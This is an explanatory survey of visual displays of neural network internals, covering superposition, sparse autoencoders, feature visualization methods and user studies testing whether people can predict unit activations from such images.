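# Visual displays of neural network internals and how well they help people understand

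## What a display of a network's internals shows and how its value is tested

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which an automatic training procedure tunes until the outputs are right. When the network runs on an input, it also produces new numbers at every stage. Anyone with access to the model can print all of these numbers, but people can learn almost nothing from a printout. Researchers therefore draw them as images, maps, grids of coloured cells and graphs, or build articles around interactive figures. Some of these displays serve interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Others are for engineers debugging a model or for people learning how such models work.

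### Layers, units and activations

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in the resulting list is a unit, or neuron, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. A layer's activations form a vector, so a layer of 512 units places every input at a point in a 512-dimensional space.

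Image networks run the same detectors, called channels, at every position in the picture. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article about the image classifier GoogLeNet, therefore draws the activations of one layer as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel. A slice at one position shows everything the layer detected there, and a slice at one channel shows where in the image that detector responded.

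Most current language models are transformers. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work, a process animated by the teaching tool of the same name. The model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and converts each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to a running vector at that position, called the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts this vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one as the next token, and runs again to produce the one after that.

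No display shows every number computed inside a large model. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model, has 126 layers and a residual stream 16,384 numbers wide, so a 20-token prompt produces about 41 million numbers in the residual stream alone.

### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

Some units come close to standing for one thing, but many do not, which makes displays harder to build. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

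The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A feature is a direction in activation space that appears to stand for one concept, and on this account a network has more features to represent than it has units. The network fits them in by giving them overlapping directions. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features seldom appear together.

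*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how one number can store two features. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂. Applying the ReLU to h recovers the first feature, and applying it to −h recovers the second. This readout fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and h = 0. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, both are present on one in 10,000 inputs, and the readout accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear readout, without the ReLU, never accounts for more than half of the variance, however rare the features are.

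When three features lie in two dimensions at 120 degrees to one another, the ReLU readout again recovers any feature that appears alone. The two units are the axes of the plane. At most one of the three directions can be perpendicular to a given axis, so each unit responds to at least two features, and a picture of what drives that unit would mix them.

Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features at right angles are rotated 45 degrees from the units' axes, both units respond to both features even though the feature directions do not overlap. The evidence from real networks is indirect. *Toy Models of Superposition* cites as support that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of the image network InceptionV1 and are extremely common in the first MLP layer of language models. According to the same report, superposition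 itself is likely to carry over from toy models to real ones, but it is much less certain that the neat geometry will.

If features cut across units, then a better display needs some way to pull them apart. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on recorded activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature values:

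f = ReLU(Eh + b)

Here E is a matrix with one row per feature and b is a list of offsets. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions:

ĥ = Df + c

Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and c is another list of offsets. In the basic version, training minimises the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Some later designs drop the second term and keep only the k largest feature values on each input.

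This loss does not reward features for being meaningful to people or for playing a part in the network's computation. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. This result should worry anyone who builds displays on these features.

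Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses sparsely active features, but it uses them to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace that layer. Researchers use transcoders to trace how features at one stage affect features at a later one, and they display these effects in attribution graphs.

### Four choices behind any display

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes an interface as a set of elements, each with content, a presentation style, a way of dividing up the network's layers, and operations such as filtering. A slightly simpler division into four choices works for everything from a heatmap to an interactive article. The designer chooses which component to show, how to summarise it, how to lay out the summary, and what the reader can change.

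In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built and tested a browser tool of the same name for people without a research background. Its central view is a grid of the residual stream, with a row for each input token and a column for each layer. The tool summarizes the residual stream with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into the tokens it comes closest to. Each cell shows the top token, with darker shading for higher probability. Readers can type their own prompt, click a cell for the full ranking, or drag a cell from one prompt's grid to another's, which copies that activation across and reruns the model.

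Each choice leaves out information. The display reduces a residual-stream vector of thousands of numbers to one word and a shade of colour, and another summary of the same vector could lead a reader to a different conclusion. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the same problem in image networks. Tens of thousands of individual neurons are too many for a person to look through, and even hundreds of channels can overwhelm, but summing over channels or positions loses information. The article uses matrix factorisation to find a handful of groups of neurons that tend to act together on one image. This makes the display small enough to read, but the groups apply only to that image.

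What readers can learn from a display depends partly on what they can change in it. With a fixed figure, they have to trust that the designer picked a typical example. If they can enter new inputs, they can check whether the example is typical, and if they can also alter an activation, they can check whether the network's output depends on it.

### How accurately people read the marks

After choosing a summary, the designer needs a visual encoding, which is the rule that maps data to marks on a screen. For example, the darkness of a cell may represent a probability, and the thickness of a line may represent the strength of a connection.

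The best-known guidance comes from Cleveland and McGill (1984), who in *Graphical Perception* ranked ten elementary judgements by how accurately they expected people to make them. Position along a shared scale came first, then position along separate, matching scales. Length, direction and angle tied for third, followed by area, then volume and curvature, and finally shading and colour saturation.

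They then ran two experiments, each with 51 people in the final analysis. In one, participants looked at bar charts and estimated what percentage a smaller bar, or section of a bar, was of a larger one. Average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when they compared lengths as when they compared positions on a common scale. In the other, errors were nearly twice as large for angles in pie charts as for positions in bar charts. The rest of the order was a hypothesis based on psychophysics and their own experience with graphs. Their 1986 follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception*, also covered area and placed it last of six judgements. Heer and Bostock's *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception* (2010) repeated parts of the work with online participants and found largely the same order.

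Area does badly because people systematically misjudge it. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 105 people to estimate the values of single marks with no axes or gridlines. On the curve that best fits their answers, the perceived value of a square is about 56% of the maximum when its true value is 25%, compared with about 35% for a line centred on the screen. This matters because many network displays use encodings from the lower half of the order. One of the grids in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows activation strength through the area of cells, and PatchLens shows probability through shading.

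But the order applies only to reading off values. When Lee and colleagues flashed a group of marks for a tenth of a second and asked whether one was an outlier, area gave the highest detection rate, though they caution that other cues in the images may explain part of this. *The Risks of Ranking* (2022) cites studies in which the order did not hold for other tasks, including comparing averages across many points. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop running such studies, because what people see depends on the whole image and not on the encoding rule. Their main example is the rainbow colour scale, which visualization researchers have long condemned. In one experiment, people were best at spotting which of four maps differed from the rest when the maps used this scale. In another, the scale lost its advantage when the difference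 was a small local shape.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than the title of that paper suggests. Cleveland and McGill's order is still good advice when a reader needs to know which of two links in a graph is stronger, and by how much. It helps little when the reader is scanning a grid for a pattern, so the designer has to test the actual picture.

Besides reading the marks in a display correctly, people must connect them to what they represent in the network. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop on the logit lens with 13 philosophy graduate students, ten of whom had little or no familiarity with heatmaps. Participants struggled to connect the heatmap to the residual stream it depicted, a problem that better colours would not have solved.

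### Faithful displays and plausible ones

A display is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network computes, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. It can have either property without the other. A table of raw activations is perfectly faithful but unconvincing, while a tidy picture of a "dog detector" may persuade viewers even if the unit also responds to car bonnets.

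Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to an output, have a poor record. Lincroft and colleagues summarise earlier findings that these maps often look much the same whether or not the model has learned anything, and that users credit highlighted regions with influence they do not have. The logit lens can also mislead. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by the final layer, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top token, but the grid looks just as clear in these cases.

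How much faithfulness a display needs depends on what its designer claims. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The first and weakest is that the activations carry some information about a feature. The second is that a given kind of readout can recover the feature's value accurately, the third is that researchers have found its actual direction, and the fourth is that the network behaves the same when they swap in the reconstruction. The fifth is that changing the feature changes the output by the claimed route. The sixth, which Shi and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness, is that the account predicts what would happen under changes that nobody used to construct it. A caption such as "this feature detects French" usually rests on evidence for the lower levels, but readers easily take it for a claim at the upper ones.

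### Ways of testing a display

Five kinds of test recur in the literature, and they measure different things.

In a forward simulation test, people study a display and then predict what the network or unit will do on new inputs, such as which of two photographs will activate a unit more strongly. The experimenter compares their predictions with what the network actually does, so people shown a plausible but wrong display should score poorly.

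In a harder version, people predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", and the experimenter is about to replace one of its activations with one from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. People have to predict whether the answer will change to "Paris". Someone who knows only what the activation correlates with can get this wrong, because the output may not depend on that activation.

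Knowledge quizzes suit learners. They cover general facts, such as whether a language model produces its reply all at once or one token at a time, so they measure what a person learned from a display rather than how well they can read it. Tests on a real task measure whether an engineer finds the bug, or how long it takes. These tests come closest to what practitioners care about, but the results also depend on the engineer's skill and the other tools available.

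Self-rated understanding is the easiest measure to collect and the weakest. When Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer among 61 non-experts, PatchLens users answered an average of 7.4 of 13 quiz questions correctly, compared with 8.7 for Transformer Explainer users. Yet PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. Neither difference is statistically conclusive, but the ratings alone would have slightly favoured the tool with the lower quiz score.

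A score on any of these tests means little without something to compare it to. In an invented forward simulation test, each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. People who see the display get 75% right. With 100 answers, the margin of error is about 8 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the 25-point difference from guessing. A second group answers the same questions without the display and gets 65%, because they already know something about photographs, or language, or how these networks tend to behave. The display therefore adds 10 points, and the other 15 come from what people already knew.

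The smaller gain is also harder to establish. With 100 answers in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points, which includes no benefit. With 400 in each group, it narrows to roughly 4 to 16. This assumes that the answers are independent, which they aren't when one person answers many questions.

A comparison between two displays has the same limitation. In the PatchLens study, every participant used one tool or the other and took the quiz only afterwards, so the scores cannot measure how much either tool added to what people already knew.

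## Feature visualization: images synthesised to excite one unit

Feature visualization is a way of finding out what a unit in an image network responds to. A program starts from random noise and gradually adjusts the pixels until the unit responds strongly. Researchers then guess from the finished image what the unit detects. If the image is full of fur, for example, the unit may detect fur.

### Following the gradient

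Training changes a network's weights. Feature visualization leaves the weights alone and changes the input. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the goal as

x* = arg max a(x)

where x is an image and a(x) is the unit's activation on it. At each step, the program computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the activation of making each pixel slightly brighter. It then moves all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation:

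x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

The number η sets the size of the step. Suppose a unit computes the brightness of one pixel minus the brightness of its neighbour. The gradient is +1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, so each step brightens the first and darkens the second, and an edge appears. Units deep in a network depend on the pixels in more complicated ways, so the program has to recompute the gradient after every step. The program ends at or near a local maximum, an image that no small change would make activate the unit more, but a very different image might.

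The best-known account of the method is *Feature Visualization*, an interactive article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017). In it, a(x) can be a channel's activation at one position or across the whole image, the combined activity of an entire layer, or the network's score for an output class such as "Labrador retriever". The three researchers got better images from this raw score than from the class probability, perhaps because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

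Searching a dataset for the photographs that most activate a unit is simpler than synthesising an image, but if all of those photographs show a bird against the sky, we can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the bird or to the sky. An image optimised to excite the unit should include sky only if sky raises the activation. Olah and colleagues say the main advantage of optimisation is that it separates what causes a response from what merely tends to accompany the cause.

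### Why the plain method produces noise, and how to prevent it

The plain method produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that nevertheless activate the unit strongly. Only a tiny fraction of possible pixel grids look like photographs, and the objective does not favour those. Olah and colleagues think the patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They do not fully understand where the patterns come from, but partly attribute them to layers that shrink the image by skipping or merging positions. These layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which the program adds to the image at every step.

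Researchers therefore constrain the search, often by subtracting a penalty:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much this counts. A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ (|xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|)

Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both methods suppress high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel, but they also remove real edges. A filter that smooths the image while preserving edges helps a little.

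Another remedy is to shift, rotate and resize the image at random before each step. A noise pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel no longer excites the unit when it moves, but an ear shifted by a few pixels still does. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

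They also had the program adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform computes the strength and position of each wave. They first rescaled the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and they separated the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs. These changes leave the set of local maxima unchanged but alter the path of the search, so the program may arrive at a different maximum. The images were better and developed faster. The article leaves open whether the new path is only quicker or leads to different images.

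The strongest remedy is a learned prior, in which a second network, the generator, learns to produce realistic pictures and the program searches only among those. The results are the most photorealistic, but a viewer cannot tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. If the generator has learned to draw only whole dogs, a unit that detects snouts will appear to detect dogs.

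### Several images for one unit

One optimised image may show only one of the things that a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues therefore optimise several images together and reward them for being different. For each image, they compute a table G of how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p)

The sum runs over positions p, and aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at that position. They then add a diversity term to the objective:

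C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b)

This sum runs over all pairs of different images a and b, and the cosine is high when their tables are similar.

For one unit in GoogLeNet, the single optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. Some of the images optimised with a diversity term had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better guess. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Images for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that it is polysemantic. But the diversity term can create differences that have nothing to do with the unit, such as stray eyes.

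### From DeepDream to a combined interface

According to the history in *Feature Visualization* (2017), Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2009 with minimal regularisation. Much of the later work went into finding better constraints. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced the total variation penalty, Yosinski and colleagues' *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* combined several new constraints to get clearer images, and Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google added random shifts. The Google team's early attempts produced psychedelic pictures, and the code they released as DeepDream started a small art movement. DeepDream exaggerates whatever a whole layer responds to in an image. *Feature Visualization* applied the same techniques to single units, and its appendix shows every channel in GoogLeNet.

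Those images suggested what each channel detects but did not show whether it mattered to the network's answer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* added this by combining feature visualization with attribution, which estimates how much each component contributed to an output. The interface uses the synthesised images as icons for channels. For a given photograph, it sorts the icons by activation, an arrangement that the article calls a semantic dictionary. It then estimates each channel's contribution to a class score y as

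aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ

Suppose a floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4, and the score for "Labrador retriever" rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation. The channel's estimated contribution to the score is 2. Readers can use these estimates to see which channels favour one of two competing classes. Hovering over an icon shows where in the photograph the channel responded, and clicking it shows which channels in earlier layers contributed most to it and which channels in later layers it supports.

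The article uses icons instead of verbal labels because words lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to respond to different lengths and degrees of droop, and one label would make them look identical.

The attribution half is less well supported. The formula assumes that the score changes at a constant rate as the activation changes, which may be wrong when channels interact. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges research finding many attribution methods unreliable. It argues that the estimates are well founded between adjacent layers, where the relationship is almost linear. For layers further apart, it relies on its authors' experience that attribution to high-level features is fairly consistent.

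### Newer methods for deeper networks

The 2017 recipe works poorly on many newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to a vision transformer and found that the resulting images had far more high-frequency content than photographs do. They had not seen this problem in older networks such as VGG, and adding more random transformations did not solve it.

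Their alternative, MACO, starts from the fact that each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over a set of natural photographs and optimises only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. Because r is fixed, the image can't accumulate more high-frequency energy than an average photograph. MACO still uses random crops and added noise, but it needs no penalty term or separate image generator.

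Fel and colleagues tested whether six other classifiers could recognise the class each image was meant to show. Across three source networks, the classifiers recognised 48% to 97% of MACO's images and 20% to 64% of those made with the 2017 method. MACO's images also helped people predict network responses better than the older images did. But the more natural images excited their targets less. When the researchers turned off the crops and noise, the average class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, and the images became less like real photographs.

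*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the synthetic image until activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those from reference photographs, rather than maximising the target unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, the references are the image patches that activate it most. Matching the distribution discourages images that repeat one pattern endlessly, because real photographs seldom produce as many high values in one channel as those images do. For units inside the network, *VITAL* also weights the activations by their estimated relevance to the unit, so that an image synthesised for a face detector does not include the grass behind an animal.

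The classifier ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 29% of MACO's. Participants in a user study also rated VITAL's images as clearer. But VITAL loses some of the original appeal of optimisation, because reference photographs determine what the image should resemble. If those photographs all share an irrelevant background, only the relevance estimates can keep it out of the image.

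Other researchers have applied the same optimisation to different targets. *SALVE* (2025) uses it on sparse autoencoder features, with a total variation penalty and random transformations. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) extends it to Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures by removing noise in many steps. Optimising for one ordinary channel produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and fur. Optimising for a sparse autoencoder feature from the same layer produced coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The dataset pictures that activated this feature shared a diagonal composition but no object or texture, and the composition would have been hard to spot from those pictures alone.

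### What the image leaves out

The optimised strokes for that feature produced an activation of 10.6, while the highest activation in normal use was 3 to 4. The image doesn't show how the feature behaves at ordinary activations, where it might respond weakly to many other things. These weak responses might account for most of its activity.

The constraints shape the picture too. *Feature Visualization*, a critique by Explainable Intelligent Systems, points out that researchers seldom specify the procedure in advance and instead adjust it after looking at the results. Their idea of a good picture therefore influences the pictures they publish. Szokalski and Modrzejewski report changing a setting when the new images looked better. For one feature, stronger constraints turned a muddy texture into a clean, cable-like structure that matched the dataset examples. They suggest that the constraints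 helped the program escape a poor local maximum. That may be right, but someone who had not seen the examples could not tell which picture was more accurate.

Natural-looking images can also hide a network's faults. Fel and colleagues warn that an image may have to look unlike a photograph to show accurately what a network uses, including misleading cues. Their method rules out some of these images.

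### What the images can guarantee

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its units' visualizations are misleading, while its behaviour on ordinary images stays essentially the same. An auditor therefore cannot rely on the visualizations to check a model that someone else supplied.

They then proved a limit that applies without any tampering. Suppose a person knows the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, as well as the two activation values. The person has to predict the activation f(x) on a new image. Guessing the midpoint every time gives an error of at most

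(f_max − f_min) / 2

The theorem shows that no other way of using the visualizations can guarantee a smaller maximum error, even if the person knows the function is a neural network trained in the standard way.

Visualizations of the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations don't determine how it responds to other inputs. For example, two units might each take a single input between 0 and 1, with an activation of 0 at input 0 and 1 at input 1. One stays close to 0 until the input is almost 1, while the other jumps almost to 1 straight away. Their visualizations are identical, but at input 0.5 one activation is nearly 0 and the other nearly 1. Geirhos and colleagues show that the visualizations cannot guarantee a correct answer even about whether a new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees exist only under strong assumptions, such as that the function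 is known to be a straight line with one input.

This worst-case result shows that the images cannot guarantee correct predictions, but it does not measure how often they mislead people about networks in actual use. It also assumes that the person has only images from the two extremes of activation. A set of diverse images, or photographs from across the range of activations, would provide more information.

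Their other experiment is closer to practice. They used the output units of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) because the class each one should detect is already known. In every layer, they compared the activations from a synthetic image of a class with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical for two photographs of the same class and 0 for photographs of different classes.

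In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0. In many of these layers, activations from photographs of cats were no more similar to those from synthetic cats than to those from photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a synthetic image can show the right object in unusual colours and textures, but the mismatch continued into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the images do not explain how the network processes natural photographs.

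The evidence supports that conclusion well for the case tested, but the main experiment covers only class units in one network, visualized with the 2017 method. Newer methods might do better, and VITAL probably would, because it makes activations in earlier layers resemble those from photographs. For the same reason, a good score would be weak evidence that its images explain the unit.

### Using the images as hypotheses

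Supporters of feature visualization had already answered part of this criticism. *Feature Visualization* says that the method will never provide a satisfactory understanding by itself, and checks its guesses against photographs. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* defends the images by arguing that, without a learned prior, whatever appears in them is causally linked to the unit's activation. It also examines dataset examples over a range of activations and uses diverse images to look for other causes of activation. It adds that thinking of a unit as a detector can be useful even if the unit makes mistakes.

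What causes a high activation in a synthetic image may not explain the unit's activations on ordinary images, so the defence does not fully answer the 2023 experiment. In practice, though, the two sides recommend much the same thing. Geirhos and colleagues advise using the images to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining them with other evidence such as dataset examples. They caution that even this can fail, because people can manipulate dataset examples too. An image of fur, for example, is a reason to test whether the unit responds to fur in new photographs and whether removing the fur lowers its activation.

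Changing a feature directly gives another kind of evidence. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) raise or lower the strength of a sparse autoencoder feature while a network processes a photograph. A trained decoder then turns the altered activations back into an image. This can distinguish two features that respond to the same photographs, such as one for the presence of a pattern and one for its density. But because the decoder has learned what images look like, it may add details of its own.

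The reconstructions were tested by asking a language model which of two new photographs would activate a feature more, so the results do not show whether people would benefit. Four datasets and two networks gave eight comparisons. When the language model already had photographs with high and low activations, adding the reconstructions raised its accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven comparisons and lowered it by 0.7 points in the other. When it had only high-activation photographs, adding low-activation ones helped more than adding reconstructions in all eight comparisons.

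## Experiments on whether people can predict a unit from its images

A researcher who decides from a synthesised image that a unit detects fur is guessing. One way to check the guess is to ask people to predict how the unit will respond to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believe was the first such test on units inside an image network. They used the 2017 method of feature visualization on GoogLeNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same detectors across the whole picture.

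### Choosing between two photographs

In a typical trial, the participant sees two blocks of nine reference images, one with images that raise the unit's activation and the other with images that lower it. Between the blocks are two new photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. One photograph produces an activation near the top of the unit's range, and the other produces one near the bottom. The participant has to pick the photograph that activates the unit more.

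Suppose the images in the first block are full of curved, furry strokes and those in the second are smooth and blue. If the new photographs show a terrier and a yacht, the terrier is the obvious choice. The participant clicks a number from 1 to 3 beside it to record both the choice and their confidence, and then learns whether they were right. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time on average.

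Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time (±4 points, two standard errors) with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time (±2 points) with a simple baseline, the ImageNet photographs with the most extreme activations. They were also more confident with the photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. With no reference images, they did little better than chance.

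The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a display's explanation utility as the improvement it gives over no display. By this measure, the synthetic images added roughly 30 points, and the photographs, which take no optimisation to produce, added roughly 40.

A second experiment with 23 people varied the display. With nine images from each end, the scores were 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only one highly activating image, the scores fell to 64% and 73%. Many publications show a single optimised image per unit, so their readers probably learn less than they could from a larger set. Three participants said that the images from the low end were important to their decisions.

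Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between lay people and people who knew feature visualization or at least image networks. Participants did slightly better on units that Olah and colleagues had singled out as interpretable than on randomly chosen units, but this difference was not significant either. People disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not say how the participants had done it.

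Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are also photographs. The researchers reply, reasonably, that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. Another weakness is that the task doesn't measure whether participants can separate features that appear together, although helping them do so was supposed to be the main advantage of synthetic images. A participant who thinks a unit detects sky will get the trial right even if it actually detects birds, as long as the test photograph shows both.

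### Covering part of the picture

Reviewers and audiences raised this point about causes, so the same group designed a second task. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel patch covering a different place. They put the patch where it lowers the activation most in one copy, and where the activation stays highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activates the unit more, and so had to judge which patch changes the activation more. Someone who has correctly worked out that the unit responds to a dog's head should choose the copy in which the head is visible.

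The experiment involved 323 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The main comparison used five groups of 50 people, and each person judged 18 units from GoogLeNet. The groups differed only in their reference images. The first group saw nine synthetic images, the second saw nine photographs, and the third saw five photographs and four synthetic images. The fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that affected the unit most, which should have made the task easier. The fifth saw no reference images.

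People shown synthetic images scored 68% according to the paper's abstract and 67% according to its results section. People shown the other three displays scored 66% to 67%, and people shown no display scored 60%. The differences between the displays were not significant, but people scored significantly higher with each display than with none.

People can beat chance without a display because they know that covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering a patch of sky. Two simple rules that use no reference images were each right 63% of the time; one was to always choose the copy in which the main object is visible. People with a display scored 6 to 8 points higher than people without one, but only 3 to 5 points higher than these rules.

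The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The group also repeated part of the earlier experiment online and again found that photographs helped people more than synthetic images. The task's design may partly explain the low scores, since a square of fixed size can't cover an ear without also covering some of the background. Scores were higher when the two patches had very different effects, and they varied a lot from unit to unit. One unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black was fairly easy to predict, while people did clearly worse than chance on another.

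A coarse task should limit scores for all the displays, though, and synthetic images should have done better on this one if they isolate causes better. With margins of error of about 4 points, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely for these units. Adding synthetic images to photographs, as many researchers do, did not help either.

### Newer and larger networks

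Both studies used GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Researchers had reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to read. A network with more units might less often store several features in one, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this by using the two-photograph task to compare nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

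People scored about 80% for all nine networks when they had photographs as references. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. Units in networks that classified images more accurately were no easier to predict from photographs, and they seemed harder to predict from synthetic images.

Photographs also worked better than synthetic images in every network where the researchers tried both. They had worried that the 2017 method was tuned to GoogLeNet, so they adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit. They didn't test synthetic images for vision transformers because no method of generating them seemed sound. Synthetic images worked better for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its ordinary counterpart.

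People rated how confident they were in their answers. Their confident answers were more often right for almost all the networks when they used photographs, but for two networks at most when they used synthetic images. People therefore have little reason to trust their confidence when they use synthetic images.

All of these scores are for test photographs from the very ends of a unit's range, so they may overstate how well people can predict the unit's response to other images. Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for two networks by keeping the same reference images but taking the test photographs from less extreme positions, starting with the 99th percentile. Such photographs still excite the unit more than 99% of the dataset does, yet accuracy dropped sharply with photographic references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. With photographic references, they also tested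 the 95th and 85th percentiles, and accuracy fell further.

In a dataset of a million photographs, 10,000 lie above the 99th percentile. The nine reference images come from the top of that group, and what people learn from them barely helps with images at its lower edge. The researchers considered whether the harder test was unfair, because a unit might respond to one thing at its peak and to something else below it. They found no separate cluster of high activations that would suggest this, only a distribution with one hump that tapers off smoothly. That makes a sudden change in behaviour less likely, but it does not rule out a gradual one. Either way, someone who labels a unit from its top images cannot assume that the label covers most of what the unit does. Units with high scores on the easy task also did not reliably stay readable on the harder one.

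### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore automated the two-photograph task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their Machine Interpretability Score relies on DreamSim, a model tuned to match people's judgements of how alike two images look.

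Call the two sets of reference images E⁺ and E⁻, and the two test photographs q⁺ and q⁻. The program computes s(q, E), the average similarity between a test photograph and the images in a set. It then works out how much closer each test photograph is to the high set than to the low set:

Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

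The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The researchers set the scaling factor α using human data for 5% of the units that people had judged. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

Suppose the terrier has an average similarity of 0.6 to the high set and 0.3 to the low set, while the yacht has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ₊ is 0.3 and Δ₋ is −0.1. If α is 5, the estimated probability of choosing the terrier is σ(2), or about 88%.

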